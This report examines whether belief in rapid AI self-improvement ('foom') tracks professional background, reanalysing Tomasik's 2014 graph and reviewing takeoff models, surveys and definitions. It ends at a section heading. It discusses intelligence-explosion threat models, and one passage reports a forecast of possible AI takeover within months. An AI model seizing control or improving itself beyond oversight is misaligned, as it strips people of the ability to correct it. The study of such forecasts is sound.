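# Does belief in rapid AI self-improvement depend on professional background?

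## What foom means and why people ask who believes in it

"Foom" is a nickname for the forecast that an AI system, once it reaches roughly human ability, will improve itself far beyond that level so quickly that nobody outside the project has time to respond or compete. This is also called a hard takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, this happens gradually, across many projects, and society has time to adjust. Forecasters use "timelines" for the separate question of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can think that human-level AI is sixty years away but will then improve far beyond that level within days, or that it is very close but will need decades to get much further.

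The reasoning behind the forecast is older than the nickname. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad takes the argument's best-known form from the AI pioneer I. J. Good. Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Writers now use that phrase for any accelerating AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. Such progress may be fast without being as sudden or local as foom. Estimates of the speed vary widely. Haggstrom (2013), describing the scenario for outsiders, wrote of weeks or even hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days, and calls one of months or years "moderate".

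Some people have claimed that belief in foom depends on a person's career, but they disagree about which careers go with which belief. The substance of the foom debate helps explain why anyone would expect such a link.

### The feedback loop and what pushes against it

AI companies already use AI systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if such systems did all of the AI research. Better AI software would amount to more and better researchers running on the same computers, and those researchers would improve the software again. Diminishing returns work against this loop, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The analysis holds computer hardware fixed, and it requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into the rate of improvement,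 not a sudden jump in ability.

Which force is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The doublings come faster and faster if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

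That formula leaves out the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. They duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed stock of computers for their experiments, so twice the labour gives less than twice the progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later Forethought paper, multiply the exponent by a factor p to allow for this, and their median assumptions put p at about 0.3. They also guess that full automation would at first make software progress eight times faster than its recent pace of one doubling every three months, so the first doubling would take about eleven days. The table starts from those eleven days and holds r constant.

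| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last (p = 1) | Time for ten doublings (p = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last (p = 0.3) | Time for ten doublings (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 weeks | 0.90 | 11 weeks |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10 weeks | 0.97 | 14 weeks |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 years | 1.23 | 11 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. When p is 1, that gain can take weeks or a working lifetime, depending on r. When p is 0.3, r matters much less, and even a process that is slowing down reaches a thousandfold gain within a year because it started so fast.

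Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, though the median deserves little weight. They begin with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision from the research group Epoch. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, the remaining steps give a value below 1, which would mean that progress slows instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge "massive uncertainties" in every parameter.

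Its forecast is also milder than foom. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They think compressing thirty would require a major change in how AI works. The speedup they forecast would be an intelligence explosion by most people's standards, but competitors would have months to notice it.

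### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held the debate that made "foom" a term of art, in a long run of blog posts. They disagreed more about who would get AI progress than about how fast it would go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

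Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them further, and keep everything secret until it can dominate most industries. Most investors would laugh at the plan, but Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart's work had been a fair test of something like it. Engelbart saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never came close to displacing anyone, and it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson argued that useful tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and that a small team or a single AI cannot supply all of those by itself.

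Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better makes the team only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the same step makes the team 25% better. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he could not improve the part of the brain that thinks of the sentence. An AI that rewrites its own design would be improving its equivalent of that part. Yudkowsky also argued that a better-organised mind can beat any number of worse ones, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He expected AIs of different designs to find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, which would keep the gains inside one system.

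Hanson thinks a mind is more like a city, whose value lies in its accumulated contents and hardly at all in its street plan. He also argued that the great transitions of the past gave their pioneers less and less of an advantage. The first farmers contributed perhaps 20 to 50% of the later population in the places they spread to, while starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied Western Europe's descendants by less than 2.5. He still expects great change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he predicts a transition, lasting roughly a decade, to an economy dominated by AI, though he doubts that one project would capture all the gains.

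### Objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow rapidly by several orders of magnitude. First, a claim of such sustained growth is extraordinary, so it starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Second, ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks limit overall progress. If a tenth of an algorithm's work cannot be sped up, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Fourth, physical limits are getting closer, with transistors already only about ten atoms across. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases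 in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

These objections do not all hit the Forethought argument equally hard. Falling research productivity is already inside r, and it can fall a long way while r stays above 1. Thorstad's own example of computer chips makes the point. He reports an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip went on doubling every two years. That is some 21 doublings of output for a little over four doublings of effort, or an r of roughly 5. (Chips did not explode, because people supplied the research and the industry also needed ever more expensive factories.)

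The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. Davidson and Houlden's equation assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though it takes more and more thinking to replace each unit, and they flag this assumption as important. If some experiments must run at full scale and can't be sped up, the doublings stall whatever the value of r. Thorstad's demand for sustained growth is also a stronger objection to Bostrom's timescale of days and hours than to a forecast of three years' progress in one year. A reader could accept most of Thorstad's paper and still expect a short, sharp acceleration.

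### Rival claims about who believes it

So the dispute draws on software engineering, growth economics, the history of technology and the theory of minds. No profession trains people in all of these, so a person's training probably affects which considerations they find natural. In 2008 Hanson was already describing the dispute as partly one between disciplines, contrasting his "long-vetted general social science understandings" with what he called an untested theory. The claim that belief in foom follows profession has at least three versions.

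On one account, people who build working systems doubt foom and people who theorise about them believe in it. Another divides people by field, with economists doubting foom and computer scientists believing in it. The third divides them by employer, with staff of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general models) believing in foom and academics doubting it. These accounts predict different things about the same person, though people sometimes treat them all as saying that experts disagree with amateurs.

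| Person | If builders doubt and theorists believe | If economists doubt and computer scientists believe | If academics doubt and company staff believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist who builds models at a frontier AI company | Doubts | Believes | Believes |
| Computer scientist who writes theory at a university | Believes | Believes | Doubts |
| Computer science professor who builds robots | Doubts | Believes | Doubts |
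| Economist at a frontier AI company who builds nothing | No clear prediction | Doubts | Believes |

All three could still be true as weak averages over large groups. As rules about individuals they contradict each other, and the people in the best-known debate don't fit them well either. Hanson is the economist in every retelling. But Tomasik, whose 2014 graph plotted takeoff views against years in commercial software, quotes Hanson in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". His doubts might come from economics, from building things, or from neither. Yudkowsky was a theorist at a non-profit institute, so the version about employers does not cover him. Philosophers disagree with one another, since Bostrom and David Chalmers defend the idea of an intelligence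 explosion and Thorstad attacks it. Thorstad also lists Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, all major figures in AI, among its defenders.

### Brooks, Etzioni and the appeal to the people who build AI

The version about builders has been discussed most in public. In May 2015, the writer Ramez Naam observed in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all voiced fears about AI, were not AI researchers, and he quoted some people who were. The blog Slate Star Codex responded with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of prominent professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. The two lists are evidence that both kinds of researcher exist, but not of how common either kind is.

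Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, put the claim most bluntly at an MIT event in July 2017, just after Musk had called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying that the people giving such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", whereas people who work in the field know "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level".

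Brooks was talking about threats to humanity, which is a separate question from foom. A person can fear AI that spreads slowly through every institution, or expect a hard takeoff and welcome it. That September, Brooks (2017) came closer to the question of takeoff speed when he complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI systems would become and how quickly.

Also, most people do not work in AI, so most people who worry about it will not work in AI either, whatever AI researchers think. Suppose half of 10,000 researchers are worried, and 5% of a million interested outsiders are. Outsiders then make up about nine-tenths of the worried, so Brooks's remark is very nearly true, even though the researchers are ten times as likely to worry. To learn whether people who build AI are more likely to doubt, someone has to ask both groups the same question and compare the rates.

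In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the poll under the claim that few of "the people who should really know" think AI is a threat to humanity.

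The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected within weeks. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had counted Russell's own answer, "more than 25 years", as evidence that Russell was not worried. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about the risk directly, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's poll could have run under a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by the value of collecting data.

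He was right on that last point, though his data are little help in judging the fellows' views on takeoff. The quarter of respondents who answered "never" cannot believe in foom, but the other three-quarters might or might not. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2070 and superintelligence a week later would have given the same answer as one who expected fifty years between the two. Since Etzioni polled only AAAI fellows, he also had no economists, philosophers or company engineers to compare them with.

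## A 2014 graph of takeoff views against years in commercial software

Two years before Etzioni's poll, Brian Tomasik compared the views of people with different careers, which the poll could not do. Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, had worked for four years as a software engineer at Microsoft. *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* plots how hard a takeoff named people expected against how long they had worked on commercial software as of 2014. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly human-level AI.) Most of the people with long software careers expected a soft takeoff, and most of those who expected a hard one had spent little or no time in the industry.

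### What the years were supposed to capture

Tomasik writes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that he wanted to separate people who build working systems, in universities or companies, from people who analyse AI scenarios mathematically or philosophically. He used years in commercial software instead because they are more objective, though he accepted that they were less relevant. A weaker reason was that academics do not always write software to be robust or to run at large scale.

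In his longer essay on AI, Tomasik quotes a commenter called HungryHobo, who made the kind of argument Tomasik thought software builders might notice. HungryHobo reasoned that if anyone had a nearly human-level AI, the tools that could help it write software would already be helping ordinary programmers. The AI would then start with less of an advantage over everyone else than the foom scenario needs. If people learn to see such points by working on software, those with longer careers should tend to expect a softer takeoff.

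Tomasik put the graph together in a few hours and called it "not particularly trustworthy". He mostly picked people whose views he knew best. He doubted that software experience beyond the first few years adds much insight. If he is right, the difference between ten years and thirty may mean nothing. He allowed that people who do hands-on work may think less about the big picture, and Yampolskiy had told him much the same. He thought the most important caveat was that an AI that takes off slowly could also be dangerous, so the graph is not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

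### The argument over the sample

The first version of the graph included sixteen people. Tomasik shared it on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. A reader objected that the sample was very small and probably heavily selected, and that the correlation was not very interesting without the reasons these people gave for their views.

Tomasik conceded part of this. He had made the graph on a hunch after noticing a few striking examples, and he would not have plotted a comparison that he expected to show nothing. In his defence, he said that he had then added people purely according to whether he could establish their views and their years in industry. That is a fair rule, but the examples that suggested the pattern were presumably also on the graph, and a hunch will usually look right when someone checks it against the cases that prompted it.

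Another reader asked whether anyone would dismiss a graph showing that belief in some theory of the brain fell with years spent in neuroscience. The critic answered that sixteen neuroscientists out of thousands, chosen in some unexplained way, would not persuade him either. The comparison is also weak because neuroscientists study brains directly, while nobody has observed an AI takeoff. Working in commercial software gives people related experience, but how closely related is part of what the two sides disagree about.

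Mark Friedenbach complained that the graph gave Elon Musk less experience than Ben Goertzel, who has led several AI companies, when Musk was the more reliable judge of how long engineering projects take. Tomasik half agreed and added the point to his page. (Yet another reader replotted the people by birth year.)

### Counting the clear cases

Tomasik calculated no statistics, and said that he would have to be more selective about whom to include if he did. The latest version of his page listed sources for 23 people. The coding below is this report's, not Tomasik's. It leaves out three people whose views are mixed, and four (Peter McCluskey, Peter Rothman, Mark Waser and William Hertling) whose positions on the graph are based on private emails or links, without a quotation that establishes their view. That leaves sixteen people, the same number as in the first version, but only by coincidence.

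| Person | Commercial software work, as Tomasik counted it | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | None that he could find | Hard |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | About two years on a trading program, half a year planning a startup | Hard |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | A word processor and a game, sold while at school | Hard |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | A few years founding two web companies | Hard |
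| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | A little, in a mainly academic career | Hard |
| Nikola Danaylov, podcaster | None that he could find | Soft |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | None (still a graduate student) | Soft |
| Robin Hanson, economist | At least 3 years as a consultant | Soft |
| Brian Tomasik | 4 years | Soft |
| Ramez Naam, writer | 13 years | Soft |
| Eric Baum, research scientist | About 15 years, reduced "somewhat" | Soft |
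| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | About 16 years in a university computing laboratory | Soft |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | About 33 years, reduced to 20 | Hard |
| Matt Mahoney, programmer | 30 years | Soft |
| Monica Anderson, AI researcher | About 34 years | Soft |
| Dean Horak, software developer | 37 years | Soft |

Of the nine people with under ten years in commercial software, five expect a hard takeoff. Of the seven with ten years or more, only Gates does. The less experienced group is almost evenly divided, so the pattern comes from how few of the veterans expect a hard takeoff. The graph gives little support to the other half of the claim about builders, that theorists do expect one.

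Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if views were unrelated to career length. There are 8,008 ways to choose which six of the sixteen people expect a hard takeoff. In 966 of them, at least five of the six have short careers. Another 196 are at least as uneven in the opposite direction. The total is 1,162, or about one in seven (p = 0.15). Researchers conventionally require a probability below one in twenty before they rule out chance.

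That does not rule out a link. The odds of expecting a hard takeoff are 5 to 4 among people with short careers and 1 to 6 among people with long ones, an odds ratio of 7.5. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 90, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight link in the opposite direction to a very strong one in the direction Tomasik expected. A smaller p-value would not have proved much either, because these people were not a random sample of any population.

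The word "soft" also covers several different opinions. Anderson believes that seriously superhuman logic-based AI is impossible, so she may expect no takeoff at all. Horak predicts that people will gradually absorb AI into their lives until it reaches human level, which is more a prediction about the approach to that level than about what happens afterwards. Yampolskiy expects a soft rise to human level and a hard takeoff from there.

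### How much depends on single judgements

Hanson is the hardest to place by career. Tomasik did not know whether Hanson's work at Lockheed's AI centre was academic or applied, so he counted only his consulting for Xanadu, a hypertext company. *Robin D. Hanson*, his university biography, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. On another page, Hanson describes his old job as "Research Scientist in Artificial Intelligence", which sounds much more academic. His CV dates the Lockheed and NASA jobs to 1984–1993 and the Xanadu work to 1988–1991, so the consulting overlapped with both. Even if all nine years count, Hanson passes ten only if the three at Xanadu are added to them. The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary, however. On Tomasik's figures, nobody in the table falls between four years and ten, so a five-year cutoff would give the same two groups. If Hanson has nine years,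 though, a five-year cutoff would put him in the more experienced group.

Baum and Hall raise the same difficulty. Tomasik cut Baum's years because the work looked academic, though Baum did it outside universities, and kept Hall's because the work looked practical, even though Hall did it at Rutgers University. Cutting Baum's years counted against the hunch, while keeping Hall's counted in its favor. Both decisions are defensible, but someone else could easily have decided either one differently.

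Tomasik had no statement from Musk about takeoff. He inferred that Musk probably expected a hard takeoff because Musk expected human-level AI within a few years and worried a great deal about what would come next. The inference may be right, but it is based partly on Musk's view about timelines, not takeoff.

Yampolskiy's position is also less clear than it looks. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he listed more than a dozen possible obstacles to self-improving software, said such software had not been proven possible, and left open whether the process would take seconds or years. He may still have thought a hard takeoff likely, as Tomasik's page indicates, but the paper alone is not enough to put him in the hard-takeoff column.

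### People who fit neither column

Goertzel has changed his emphasis more than once. According to the quotations on Reducing Suffering, he wrote in 2010 that a hard takeoff was possible but he could not estimate the odds. In 2011 he thought minds built on his OpenCog design very probably had the properties needed for one. By 2014 he called a five-minute takeoff "pretty unlikely" and expected a "semi-hard" one, in which an AI would go from slightly below human level to far above it over a few years, with many people and institutions involved. That would be an intelligence explosion, but too slow and too widely shared to count as foom.

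Goertzel is also closer to Bostrom than the labels suggest. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) reported that Bostrom thought the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would more likely be years than decades, and agreed with him. If Goertzel read Bostrom correctly, the two men expected something similar, but the phrase "hard takeoff" is loose enough that one of them counts as a clear believer in it and the other is impossible to classify.

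Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, has written software professionally for even longer than Mahoney. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which he wrote with Goertzel, argues that a human-level AI able to understand its own design would very probably set off an explosion. The essay leaves the speed open. It says that even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level would be "an explosion of sorts", and that the first such AI might double its intelligence in two months or in five years, depending on the hardware it needed. It also dismisses the idea of a lone inventor building the machine in secret. Tomasik at first recorded Loosemore as expecting a rapid process, because Loosemore had told him so in conversation. In 2019 Loosemore asked to be placed at about the same point on the graph as Goertzel, and Tomasik moved him.

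Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, is hard to place on either axis. Tomasik gave him seven years in industry, plus a few more because he had been programming all his life, which puts him close to the ten-year line. Tomasik quotes Altman as saying that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely notice it.

Tomasik left out Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, because he could not tell whether, or for how long, Vinge had worked on commercial software. He suspected that Vinge would be an outlier from the trend, especially if academic computer science counted. The omission follows Tomasik's rule about whom to include, but it also removes someone he expected not to fit the trend. The rule may also have excluded someone who does fit it. Tomasik omitted the inventor Ray Kurzweil because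 he could not determine Kurzweil's takeoff view. Goertzel reports that Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and sixteen years would be a soft takeoff by most definitions.

Here is what happens to the count when one or two of these judgements change.

| Change | Under ten years: expect hard takeoff | Ten years or more: expect hard takeoff | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
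| None | 5 of 9 | 1 of 7 | 0.15 |
| Move Hanson to ten years or more | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.12 |
| Move Baum to under ten years | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 0.31 |
| Leave out Musk | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0.28 |
| Leave out Musk and Yampolskiy | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0.56 |
| Leave out Gates | 5 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 0.04 |
| Add Vinge as hard, with ten years or more | 5 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.33 |
| Add Goertzel and Loosemore as soft | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0.13 |
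| Add Goertzel and Loosemore as hard | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0.64 |

Leaving out Gates would make the link statistically significant, and someone who wanted that result could argue that he spent much of his time at Microsoft running the business. Counting Goertzel and Loosemore as believers would weaken the link. In every version, people with short careers are more likely to expect a hard takeoff, but the gap between the groups ranges from 22 to 56 percentage points.

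The test also wrongly treats each person as independent evidence. Goertzel argues that nearly all the main ideas in Bostrom's book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing, and that the book may have helped alarm Gates and Musk. Goertzel is a critic of both Bostrom and Yudkowsky and may overstate Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom. Still, four of the six believers in the table seem to belong to a single line of influence. On the other side, Tomasik draws on Hanson, Hall and Christiano when he argues for a soft takeoff.

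### The reasons behind the positions

The LessWrong critic had asked for people's reasons, and some of them don't fit well with the idea that builders become doubtful through their work. Mahoney has earned his living from software for thirty years, so he is close to an ideal example of a builder. Yet in the passage quoted on Reducing Suffering, he says there is no shortcut to automating human work through self-improvement and adds, "We know this mathematically."

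Yampolskiy summarises Mahoney's proof about a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes a further improved version, and so on. Mahoney showed that the information content of the nth version, meaning the length of the shortest program that would produce it, can grow no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because anyone who has the original program can recover version n by letting it rewrite itself the right number of times. The only extra information needed is the number n, and a million takes about 20 binary digits to write down. So after a million rewrites the program contains hardly any information that was not there at the start.

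The result is a weaker objection to foom than it sounds, because it covers only a program that works alone, with no data or experiments to learn from. Information content is also a poor measure of ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program containing little more than those rules can, with enough computing time, work out how to play extremely well. Whatever its merits, this is the kind of argument a theorist would make, though here it comes from a builder.

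Tomasik's own case is mixed. He had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, partly out of respect for him and without thinking hard about the details. In early 2014 a friend pointed out that computing power severely limits human-level minds, and suggested that advances would be slow and would spread through society. Tomasik found the soft view increasingly convincing as he read more. He does appeal to experience when he defends it, saying that in his own work the data mattered more than the choice of machine-learning algorithm. But by his account, his friend's argument and his reading changed his mind, in the same year that he made the graph.

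### Two camps

Below the data, Tomasik added a table that helps explain the graph. He thought futurists interested in AGI fell into roughly two camps. One gathered around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Its members gave a relatively high probability to a hard takeoff and to AI harming people, admired elegant mathematics, and were mostly in their twenties and thirties. The other gathered around Humanity+ and similar transhumanist organisations, which want to use technology to enhance humans. Its members leaned towards a soft takeoff, worried less about harm, admired messy, complex systems, and included more people in their forties and fifties. Tomasik warned that these traits tend to go together but don't always.

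Members of each camp often thought the other was badly misguided, and sometimes harmful. People at MIRI feared that the transhumanists were speeding up the arrival of AGI, and the transhumanists feared that MIRI was demonising AGI researchers. With the camps so divided, people could easily adopt their camp's view of takeoff along with its other views.

Age alone would make the graph hard to interpret, since nobody aged 25 has spent thirty years in the software industry. Mixing two camps can also produce a correlation even if experience has no effect on anyone's opinion. Suppose each camp has 100 members. In the first, 80 expect a hard takeoff and 20 have long software careers. In the second, 20 expect a hard takeoff and 80 have long careers. Within each camp, people with long and short careers hold the same mix of views. Of the 100 people with short careers, 80 come from the first camp and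 20 from the second, so 64 + 4 = 68 expect a hard takeoff. Of the 100 with long careers, 16 + 16 = 32 do. A graph combining both camps would show a gap of 36 percentage points, due entirely to camp membership.

Tomasik would have needed many people whose careers are unusual for their camp to separate the effect of camp from the effect of career, and he had very few. Hanson was a research associate at FHI, but he had spent nine years programming and expects a soft takeoff, so his career predicts his view better than his affiliation does. Danaylov also expects a soft takeoff, but he has no software career that Tomasik could find and runs a podcast on transhumanist themes, so his affiliation is the better predictor. Goertzel, a builder, holds a mix of the two camps' opinions, since he agrees with Bostrom about how short the gap to superhuman AI will be but disagrees that it will probably end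 in human extinction.

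## How to measure belief in rapid self-improvement

Tomasik had to work out people's positions from essays, emails and stray remarks. A survey can ask everyone directly, but "Do you believe in foom?" would mean different things to different people. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, uses "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably in its introduction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a much wider term, "recursive self-improvement", for any process in which AI systems build better ones, even if the gains soon die out. Someone could believe in recursive self-improvement in this sense and expect nothing dramatic to follow.

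Asking about an "intelligence explosion" is not much better. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and defined the term for them: AI builds more advanced AI, faster and better each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", until the process no longer needs people. All but two were comfortable discussing this as the natural result of automating AI research, though they differed widely on when it would happen and how quickly. A yes-or-no question would have put nearly all of them in one group. The definition is also inconsistent. If each step is faster than the last, the doubling time shrinks, but in exponential growth it stays constant, and AI software already grows exponentially.

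A survey writer has to decide where takeoff starts and ends, how long it lasts, how many projects take part, and what kinds of answers people can give. Any of these choices can put a respondent in the wrong group.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts earlier because he thinks people disagree more about the period before that. He counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. One success, such as self-driving vehicles, could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already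 be transforming the economy. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a "superhuman coder". A company with this system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. People might still have to choose the experiments. The next milestones are an AI that matches the best human researchers at all of AI research, one that is vastly better than they are, and superintelligence, which leads the best human professional in every cognitive task by twice as much as that professional leads the median one.

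Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI help would need about 4, 19 and 95 years for the three steps. They expect AI to make software progress 5 times faster at the first milestone and 2,000 times faster at the last, so more than a century of work would take about a year. But if the first milestone comes in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

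| Definition | Start | End | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's main definition | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them | About 3 years |
| Bostrom's definition, with Davidson's estimate | AI does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional | AI far surpasses people at nearly all of them | Under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | About 1 year |

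The first two rows can both describe the same person's view of the future. Someone who expects AI to take twenty years to get from 20% to 100%, and then a week to reach superintelligence, believes in a slow takeoff by Davidson's definition and a very fast one by Bostrom's. Yampolskiy holds a view of this kind, expecting a soft rise to human level and a hard takeoff from there.

An early starting point can also be out of date by the time people answer. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A question that began "once AI does a fifth of AI research" would now be partly about the past. (Davidson's 20% refers to the whole economy, so his clock has not necessarily started.)

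The choice of end point matters especially when comparing professions. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, such as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He decided against it because AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks limited its effect on output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society. An economist who expects superhuman AI within a year, followed by a decade of slow adoption, would look like a sceptic in a survey that measured growth. If economists think about adoption more than computer scientists do, that survey would find a gap between the professions even if both expected the same AI capabilities.

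### Fast, smooth and shared

People use "soft takeoff" for both smooth takeoffs and slow ones, but the takeoff in Davidson's model is smooth and can still be fast. His best guess is that "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, must grow 10,000-fold between his starting point and his end point. Human investment alone would achieve that in about eight years. When he adds AI's own contribution to the research and varies the uncertain inputs, the median falls to about three years, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A survey that offered only "gradual" and "sudden" would group Davidson with people who expect AI to spread over half a century.

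Christiano is a similar case. Tomasik placed him on the soft side in 2014. He and Yudkowsky later disagreed about whether progress would be smooth, though both expected it to transform the world. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano was predicting in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, with a possible AI takeover in six to twelve months, which is compatible with expecting smooth progress.

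Surveys can express speed in calendar time or as a multiple of the normal pace, and the same forecast can also seem fast on one measure but slow on the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes "a century in a decade", a tenfold speed-up that would still give governments and competitors years to react. A survey that counted every tenfold speed-up as foom would classify people who expect this one as believers.

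Multiples do have the advantage of being easy to picture. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) to consider a world in which AI matches top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. They estimated the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast, which METR explained as three recent years' worth of improvement every year. The question and its starting point are clear, but a threefold speed-up falls well short of foom, and the 2027 deadline limits the question to worlds where AI reaches that level very early.

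None of these definitions specifies how many projects are involved, even though that was the main dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Someone who expects six rival companies to reach superintelligence in the same year might answer every question about speed as Yudkowsky would without believing in foom.

### Three questions for AI researchers

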